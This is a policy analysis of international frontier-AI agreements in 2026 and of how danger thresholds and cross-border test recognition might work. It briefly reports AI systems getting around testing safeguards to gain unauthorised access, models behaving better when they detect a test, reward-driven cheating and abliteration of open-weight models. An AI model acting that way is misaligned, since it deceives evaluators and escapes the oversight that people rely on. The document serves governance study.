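G7 leaders returned to the subject at their June 2026 summit in Evian, France, where they promised closer ties on AI and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Because the G7 includes the United States but not China, an agreement there could cover most of the leading developers but none of the Chinese ones.

A wider group of governments acted three months later. On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with signatures from leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and from the president of the European Commission. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised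 access to real-world systems. They made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
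- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The number of signatories soon changed. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), 21 countries and the Commission had signed by 22 September, but the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not. Reports conflict on whether France joined later.

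The Call consists of requests, so nobody can breach it. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because a company can impose a test only on itself and can later drop it. A government can require testing by law. Eight of the first 20 countries belong to the EU and already do this through the AI Act, but the other signatories did not promise to do the same.

The third request is the most ambitious and the vaguest. An institution could publish standards with little cooperation. To enable verification, it would need access to companies' models or data centres, or to governments that have such access. To convene states when a model crosses a threshold, it would need an agreed threshold and someone to measure models against it. The signatories left all of this open, along with what the states would do once they met.

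The UN Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September. The Council's five permanent members can each veto a resolution, and none of them was on the Call's list two days earlier. The later Paris text mentions this meeting and the one at Evian only as groundwork for cooperation.

Some campaigners wanted faster and narrower action. Brakel (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, responded to the Call in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, with less and less human involvement. The three requests do not mention it, though one of the thresholds for bringing states together could presumably cover automated research.

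### The Paris Declaration

President Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, some in Paris and others by video. The Dutch government's copy of the resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The French presidency published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which is easy to confuse with the September Call.

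The counts differ here too. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, listed six governments and ten companies on 10 November, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but including the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably better to use because it comes from a signatory.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are also missing from the Dutch list. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed the White House Accord six weeks before, so they were not opposed to voluntary promises in principle. Only five of the nine governments had been on the Call's first list. The European Commission and Germany had both backed the Call but are not among the Paris signatories.

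The declaration has three parts, which cover evaluating models, responsibility for harm and sharing information. Some of its promises are worded much more strongly than others. The table lists the main promises.

| Subject | What the signatories promise | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation | To establish a common framework for testing models and managing their risks, building on existing ones | Hard to say, because there is no deadline |
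| Test results | To publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Publishing nothing, unless a signatory considers all its findings sensitive |
| Known risks | Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Hiding a known risk |
| Outside testing | Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Refusing a test, unless the developer can argue that it was not appropriate |
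| Shutdown | Developers will have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use | Having no such mechanism |
| Incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents alike and sharing them promptly | Nothing |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure, confidential channels for raising concerns | Offering no channel |

The common framework is the part of the declaration most relevant to harmonisation. Signatories want shared technical standards and test methods for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. They could build on the work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the declaration points to. This group of government testing bodies began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security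 Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that the network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. The United States is a member, along with the EU, South Korea, Kenya and six others, but China is not. American officials could therefore help write the test methods even if their government never signs the declaration.

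The standard format for results would let officials compare two institutes' tests of the same model, but each country would still decide what score is too high, because the signatories did not agree on a common limit.

The shutdown promise covers models in training and models that a company uses only internally, which several national rules barely cover. But developers promised only to have a switch and did not say when they would use it. In Seoul, companies also agreed on when they would have to stop, which made those commitments firmer, at least on paper. The shutdown promise is also limited to models "within their control", which excludes any model that people have already downloaded. Developers acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", which means altering an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but they did not promise any particular remedy.

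The Paris declaration's language is softer than that of the Call, which came out seven weeks earlier. The Call proposed mandatory testing before release, while the Paris signatories offered support for outside testing where appropriate. The Call also raised the possibility of an international institution, but the signatories' promise was limited to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". One likely reason for the softer language is that companies signed the declaration and had to accept every line, whereas governments wrote the Call as a list of things for others to do. In exchange, the declaration contains commitments by companies that build frontier models, which the Call lacks.

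### What the promises mean in a country without a law

One passage of the Paris Declaration looks much firmer than the rest because it commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. How much this requires depends on the country. The EU AI Act already applies to frontier developers in France, but Britain had no comparable statute when it signed.

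Nine days after the Paris meeting, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to examine models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop a dangerous model, and protection for whistleblowers. Britain had endorsed several of these measures, in some form, in Paris.

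Suppose a company that signed the declaration is training a new model in Britain in 2027. Its own tests suggest the model gives novices serious help with a biological weapon. The company tells nobody, turns down an outside evaluator and continues training.

The company has broken its promise to disclose known risks. Turning down the evaluator may also be a breach, though the company can say that outside testing was not yet appropriate. It has kept the shutdown promise because it has a working switch, even though it has chosen not to use it. An employee might report the problem if the government has set up the confidential channel it promised. British officials could then ask the company to stop, but according to the committee they have no clear statutory power to order it to. The strongest response would be available if the company later put the model on sale in the EU, because the AI Office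 could then demand information and seek a fine under the AI Act, which applies independently of the declaration.

### Does the Paris text lack teeth?

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that it does, and also noted that there were no shared risk limits. CeSIA had already joined two other organisations on 24 September in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. The Paris Declaration has no such limit, so a signatory could hand its entire research programme over to AI systems and still keep every promise in the text, provided it disclosed the known risks and could switch the systems off.

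The best reply to CeSIA is that governments cannot enforce a limit until they can measure whether a company has crossed it. Two countries might agree to ban models above a certain level of danger, then find that the same model is over the limit on one country's tests and under it on the other's. On this view, common tests and comparable results must come first, and companies will help develop them more willingly if they do not expect an immediate penalty. The UK's AI Security Institute takes roughly this approach. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said it was not trying to mandate requirements for developers but wanted to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards.

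This reply has some merit, since lawmakers did build on companies' earlier voluntary policies. But it is a better defence of common tests than of the whole declaration. Governments can require companies to report thefts and protect employees who raise the alarm before the science of evaluation is finished. Some limits might also need less precision than the reply implies. A rule that people must review and approve each major step in an AI-run research project, for example, would not depend on a test score, though inspectors would still have to check that the reviews were real.

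On 30 November the AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A defender of the declaration could cite this as a reason not to write immature methods into binding rules, while CeSIA could cite it as a reason to limit what companies build until the methods improve.

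The missing deadlines are harder to defend, because adding dates would have required no new law or better tests. The Paris signatories did not say when the common framework, the repository or the whistleblower channels should be ready, so a signatory that has done nothing by the end of 2027 can still say that work is under way. The Seoul commitments also had no penalties, but they had a date, so outsiders could name the six companies that failed to deliver.

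### Dumfries House and the Manchester Compact

The newest text, the Dumfries House Principles, involved the widest range of American companies but has the least bearing on rules. On 4 December 2026 King Charles hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace for the publication of the principles, which grew out of a meeting in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the organisations whose staff took part. The principles call for AI that serves people and the environment, "prudence at the frontier", human accountability and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens.

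The foundation, which ran the confidential discussions, said it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Taking part is also weaker than signing a commitment. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Amazon took part after staying out of the Paris Declaration, but they accepted nothing at the palace that a regulator could use to decide what to test or when to act.

Britain hopes to get a firmer agreement through the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which it will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out the plan on 30 November and called the proposed deal the "Manchester Compact". It would be ready for the leaders' summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027, the dates given in the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Burnham wants countries to agree on four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to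 draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes in broad terms:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, because developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

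The guardrails on openness and independent checks cover much of the same ground as the Paris Declaration, and negotiators could fairly easily turn them into duties with deadlines. The one on human control sets an aim that nobody yet knows how to guarantee for more capable systems, and the last is too broad to test. None of the four includes a danger threshold. The compact has no agreed text and no signatories, so it does not yet commit anyone to anything.

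The G20's main attraction is its membership, which includes the United States, China and India, all missing from the Paris list. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs both Washington and Beijing on board. That will be difficult because G20 leaders normally adopt texts by consensus, so any member can block or weaken a clause. G20 ministers did agree on technology principles in September 2026, but the policies described in IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) were for faster innovation, investment and growth. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press members not to set up new oversight bodies.

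The British plan's first deadline falls before Britain takes the chair. Burnham's office promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 summit in Miami, which opens on 14 December 2026. There was no sign of them by 5 December. The institute had published its October post on best practice and a letter briefing the Prime Minister on the growing risks, but neither was the promised set of standards.

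## Can one danger threshold serve every country?

By December 2026 governments had signed several joint texts without agreeing on the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to build or release without extra safeguards. They could base that threshold on how much computation went into training (a compute threshold), what the model can do (a capability threshold), or how likely it is to cause a given amount of harm (a risk threshold). Officials can measure computation fairly exactly, but it is only loosely connected to danger. They care about risk, but nobody knows how to measure it well.

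### Counting computation

For a standard language model, engineers estimate training computation with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the values that the developer adjusts during training), and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. The formula multiplies by 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the computer works out how to adjust that parameter.

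Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

That total is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about a quarter of California's 10²⁶. EU and California officials would calculate the same total and differ only on the limit. The developer can also calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

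The two governments would still need the same counting rules. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used 40 billion, N would be 40 billion and the total would fall to 4.8 × 10²⁴, below the EU's line. Officials would also have to decide whether to count the computation used to generate artificial training data and the computation used for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which the developer rewards a model for good answers. Engineers could probably settle these questions in a few meetings.

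A harder problem is that developers keep getting more ability out of each operation. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026). Yet in March 2025 Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note on Willison's blog (2025).

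Most of those Claude models therefore fall below the line in California's law, SB 53, and in New York's. One model above the line is enough to bring a developer under SB 53, but the law requires transparency reports only for models above it. Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a lower line of 10²⁵ for large developers, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's post. That would match the EU's line, but a line fixed there may soon miss equally capable models because training is becoming more efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of that improvement, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and they are all roughly three to four times a year. At three times a year, a developer could match the 2.4 × 10²⁵ model a year later with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the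 EU's line. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

More computation does not guarantee more ability either. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

Some readers of Kaplan's post concluded that international agreements based on monitoring large data centres were at risk of failing, since a secret project could now build a more capable model with less computing power. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same LessWrong discussion, thought this went too far. Kaplan said "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. And if a dangerous ability used to take 3 × 10²⁶ operations and efficiency has improved threefold, a secret project still needs 10²⁶. Nesov's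 point holds only for now, and how long it holds depends on how quickly efficiency improves.

A fixed compute threshold cannot both catch every model with a particular dangerous ability and single out the few developers at the frontier. Governments must keep lowering the threshold as efficiency improves if they want to catch every such model, and it will eventually cover universities and small firms. They may have to raise it as training runs grow if they want to watch only frontier developers, but it will then no longer cover models that were alarming two years earlier.

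### Describing a dangerous ability

A capability threshold avoids this problem, because help with a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it comes from a model trained with little computation. But countries would need to agree on what counts as help, and three leading developers word their lower biological threshold differently.

| Developer | Who gets the help | What the help leads to |
|---|---|---|
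| Anthropic | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Making and using chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| OpenAI | Novices | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | People or groups with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale, in set scenarios |

Suppose testers find that a new model helps science graduates make a known toxin that could kill about ten people, but gives them no useful help with anything contagious. OpenAI's wording seems to cover this, because the toxin is a known threat. Anthropic's probably does not, because ten deaths would fall short of a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense. Google DeepMind's wording is based on expected harm, so the answer depends on how many people would try to make the toxin, which a laboratory test cannot measure.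 Three careful, honest readers could therefore put the model in different classes based on the same test results.

The baseline matters just as much. In a hypothetical test, 20% of volunteers complete a set of laboratory tasks with the tools of 2021 (OpenAI's baseline), 45% with AI models that anyone can already download, and 50% with the new model. The new model adds 30 percentage points over the 2021 tools but five over the downloadable models.

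If developers always compare a new model with the latest ones, every release can add five points without crossing the line, even if together they make the weapon much easier to build. But if a dangerous ability is already in models that anyone can download, restricting one more model burdens its users and protects few people. A fixed baseline still seems the better choice for an international rule, because it lets everyone see when total risk has grown. Officials could still consider existing models when they decide which safeguards to demand.

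Governments could remove much of the ambiguity by agreeing on a trial's volunteers, tasks and baseline, and on how large a gain crosses the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes a suitable trial that compares novices' success with and without the model. Under a common rule, a model might cross the threshold if science graduates' success rate were 15 percentage points higher with it than with the tools available in 2021.

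Officials in two countries could apply that rule and get the same answer, but the rule would miss some dangers. A model might fail the agreed tasks and still help with a weapon that nobody thought to include. Around early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, warned in a call for research proposals that if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations and that evaluations were not on track to play that role. Testing has improved since then, but models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested.

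### Putting a number on risk

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation set limits on how often a given accident may happen. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Aircraft designers must show that a failure that would cause a catastrophic crash can be expected to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed thresholds of this form for frontier AI.

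An AI version might allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills more than 50 people. This limit would mean the same thing in South Korea as in California, and it would cover dangers that nobody had listed in advance. Governments would have to say whether it applied to each model or to the whole industry. If 50 models each carried that risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such incident would be about 1 in 200 per year.

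The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate such probabilities for AI. Take a simplified estimate of the risk that a model adds through biological weapons:

added risk per year ≈ attempts per year using the model × rise in the chance that each attempt succeeds

One expert might expect one attempt a year and think the model raises its chance of success by 1 in 100,000. That added risk is a tenth of the limit. Another might expect 20 attempts and a rise of 1 in 1,000 for each, which gives an added risk of 1 in 50, or 200 times the limit. Little evidence exists to show which expert is closer. Nuclear engineers can base their estimates on long records of failed pumps and valves. AI developers have no such record of catastrophes, and attackers, unlike failing equipment, look for ways around safeguards.

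This is a strong reason not to let a calculated probability decide whether a particular model goes on sale, since the developer could choose assumptions that give a passing result, but it is a weaker reason to avoid numbers altogether. By using numbers, the two experts would at least discover that they disagree about how many people will try. Governments could also use a risk figure once, to decide how strict a capability threshold should be, and then judge individual models by their test results. Without such a figure, it is hard to justify setting the threshold at a gain of 15 points in a laboratory trial rather than 10 or 25.

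### OpenAI's proposal to cap perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a different measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. It can be measured during training and still works as methods improve. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argued for using it to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

The calculation starts with text that the model has not seen. For each token, testers record the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss, L, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities over n tokens, and perplexity is a simple function of it:

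L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^L

If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, L would be about 0.92 and the perplexity about 2.5. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.5 equally likely options. Lower scores are better.

Pachocki reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI may be close to that range. 机器之心 gives its scores as 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model in November, so another improvement of the same size would bring log-perplexity to about 0.70.

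Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control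 of the future*, a short commentary on the post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but companies cannot be held to a limit until someone sets a number for it.

Perplexity does have an advantage over a compute threshold. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a third of the computation, the new model could fall below a compute threshold, but its perplexity would stay the same. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a post by a METR employee, speaking personally, who called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

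### What a perplexity limit would miss

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's in return, but argued against using perplexity alone as a limit. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

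| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Claude shows the same pattern. Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but doesn't limit how capable it can be.

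In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. On this estimate, a cap would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, whose developers would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning if they could not improve pretraining.

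Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one developer's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250. The first model scores 0.90 per token and the second 0.72, so only the second seems to be near OpenAI's danger range. Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would favour OpenAI. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. They are probably right, since testers could divide the total loss by the number of characters and use one shared set of texts. The companies currently do neither, so Anthropic's published losses, such as 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, cannot be compared with OpenAI's.

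A developer could also make its loss look worse on purpose. The simplest way is to have the model give zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. A single Z in the test text then makes the loss infinite, but the model remains useful for almost everything. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) uses this example to show why auditors would need to read the training code and data. Kaplan described subtler methods, such as changing how training winds down or adding a second training objective. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a worse one costs the company almost nothing. By contrast, a developer that wanted a low capability score would have to make its product worse or lie about the results.

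Kaplan also thinks a cap on pretraining could make models less safe by pushing developers towards small models with very heavy reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's evidence comes from four models that went through later training together. On its audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, scores ranged from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan called this preliminary, because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves monitors less to read.

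Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still think a perplexity limit would be worth having. They expect auditors to notice the crudest cheating, and think developers could add rules on later training once a first standard existed. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit stopped companies from using them. If a company then broke the agreement, or a thief passed the methods to a rival, progress could jump. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit that research too.

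Their verdict is reasonable for a handful of companies that want to slow down together. But perplexity is a poor danger threshold for an international rule, because a model can become much more dangerous while its perplexity stays the same. It would work better as an early warning for officials to prepare new tests.

### Red lines

Some campaigners and scientists want governments to ban certain things outright instead of setting thresholds for safeguards. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 public figures signed in September 2025, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. CeSIA, the French group that later criticised the Paris Declaration, helped organise the call. Governments had not reached such an agreement by 5 December 2026.

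Chinese and Western scientists had proposed specific lines in Beijing in March 2024. They wanted no AI system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and none to substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. "Substantially" raises the same questions about baselines and novices as the company thresholds. The scientists also wanted to rule out any system able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI's Astra, which the company rated critical for cyber capability, arguably crosses this line, yet OpenAI went on to prepare the model for release.

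Countries may agree more easily to ban certain conduct than to ban AI systems with certain abilities. For example, they could forbid anyone to let an AI system copy itself to outside computers without permission. Inspectors would look for evidence of such copying and would not need to measure how capable the system was. But a ban on conduct takes effect only after someone has built a system that can break it.

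### Using a filter and then tests

Since each measure fails in a different way, a workable scheme would probably use several in sequence. Developers would notify a regulator before any training run above a fairly low compute threshold, such as 10²⁵ operations. After training, every model above that threshold would take a general capability test, as would any smaller model from a developer whose earlier models had scored near the frontier. Models that scored above an agreed level would then undergo the expensive trials for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and the safeguards required of the developer would depend only on the results of those trials.

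Under this scheme, if a model used 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations but has a low general score, its developer only has to file a notice and run a cheap test. Another model might use only 6 × 10²⁴ operations but match the leading models because of heavy reinforcement learning. A compute threshold alone would miss this second model, but the general test catches it if its developer is already on the regulator's list. If a new developer with an efficient method isn't on the list, governments might learn of its model only through its public release or a whistleblower.

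The EU already has part of this. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can put a model that falls below the compute line in the stricter class if it is as capable as the models in that class, and a developer whose model is above the line can argue that it does not belong there. Kaplan's alternative to a perplexity cap would keep loss as an early warning and add measures that no law yet uses: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed in September that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee the AI agents doing it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also argued that AI's share of development work and the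 quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. These measures are newer than the others, and two companies could easily count "AI-performed research" differently.

Someone would have to keep all this up to date, and existing procedures run at different speeds. The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. In California, a state department recommends changes each year, but legislators have to pass them. If each government updated its own numbers, their thresholds would soon differ.

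One way around this is to let a technical body propose new figures every year, which take effect everywhere unless enough governments object by a deadline. The International Maritime Organization amends many ship-safety rules this way. The technical body would adjust the compute threshold for gains in efficiency and replace tests that had become too easy for models. Governments would still decide how much risk to accept, since that is a political choice engineers have no special authority to make. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the obvious candidate for the technical work, but China is not a member, so it is unlikely to let the network change the rules for Chinese developers.

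## How could one country trust another's tests and audits?

Suppose the EU and Japan agree on a danger threshold, and a laboratory in Tokyo finds that a new model falls below it. Before relying on that result, the EU's AI Office would want to know whether the laboratory used an agreed method, whether its staff were skilled enough to find a dangerous ability, and whether the developer gave them enough access. It would also want confirmation that an independent body had checked the laboratory, and an agreement that lets the EU accept a foreign result.

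Countries have had arrangements for accepting each other's tests of toys, phones and other ordinary products for decades. For frontier AI models, governments and companies have started work on test methods, who should do the testing, and what access testers should get. As of December 2026, there appears to be no accreditation for laboratories that test these models for dangerous abilities, and no agreement under which one country accepts another's results.

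### How a toy's test result crosses a border

A laboratory in Vietnam might test painted toys for lead before a factory ships them to Australia. To be credible abroad, it follows ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The laboratory must show that its methods work, that its staff can use them, that it calibrates its instruments and knows how uncertain each result is, and that commercial pressure does not affect its findings.

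Vietnam's accreditation body sends assessors to check all this and watch the staff at work. It then accredits the laboratory for particular tests, so accreditation to test paint for lead doesn't cover testing fabric for flammability. The laboratory also takes part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories and compares their results.

Accreditation bodies need checking too, and since 2001 they have checked one another under an arrangement created by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). Assessors from other countries examine each body, and the bodies that pass agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own. The arrangement does not bind governments. An Australian regulator can use the Vietnamese report if Australian rules or a trade agreement allow it, and the regulator still applies Australia's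 own limit to the lead level recorded in the report.

| What a regulator needs | Lead in a toy's paint | Dangerous abilities in a frontier model, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed method | Published standard test | Guidance on automated tests only |
| Competent tester | Regular proficiency tests | Three published joint exercises |
| Sufficient access | Anyone can buy the toy | The developer usually decides |
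| Accredited body | National accreditation, checked by foreign peers | None for these tests |
| Recognition agreement | ILAC arrangement, plus national rules or trade agreements | None; the Paris signatories promised comparable results, not acceptance |

A developer can already get an accredited certificate for how it manages AI, under the standard ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers procedures, such as who reviews risks and how often, so a developer could hold one and still sell a model that helps people make weapons.

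A toy contains as much lead at home as in the laboratory, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, and better paperwork won't fix that. Car regulators had this problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel engines ran software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Approval in one EU country let a car be sold in all of them, so the false results spread across the EU. Mutual recognition of AI tests would spread a mistake in the same way.

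A new ISO standard can take up to 36 months, according to the OECD's *Leveraging the standards and quality assurance system for global challenges*, though ISO can produce a less formal workshop agreement in under a year. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggested that safety institutes in like-minded countries could move first on thresholds and tests, while a separate track with China covered matters such as incident response plans. A small group would be faster, but countries outside it would have less reason to accept its standards.

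### Three institutes, one model, different scores

The closest thing to a proficiency test for AI took place in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same public sets of questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published their scores.

| Institute | School maths problems, % correct | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
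|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The maths scores should have been close, because all three teams used much the same approach. When they compared code and transcripts, they found differences in how their software extracted answers from the model's text and in how much text they let the model write. Fixing these differences raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points, although the model had not changed. The two countries' biology triggers in the earlier example were only five points apart, so an error of this size could decide whether a model needs extra safeguards.

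The reading scores differed by more than nine points for another reason. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get. The American score is probably closer to what the model can do, which is what tests against a danger threshold should measure.

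In July 2026 the network addressed part of this in its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under it, evaluators should always score answers the same way, but they may vary the instructions when they want a model's best performance. A careless or friendly laboratory could therefore report a low score because it did not try very hard. A recognition agreement would probably also need to set a minimum effort, such as a number of expert hours.

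The NAAIMES guidance covers only tests that software can grade. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, and trials that measure how much a model helps people. Those trials provide the most direct evidence of whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, so regulators still have no agreed version of the method they most need.

Even an agreed method would leave room for chance. If 18 of 100 volunteers complete a laboratory task with a model's help, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

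1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points

A second laboratory could run the same trial properly and get 12% or 24%. With 1,000 volunteers the margin of error falls to about 2.4 percentage points, but few laboratories could afford a trial that large.

### Testing agents in nine languages

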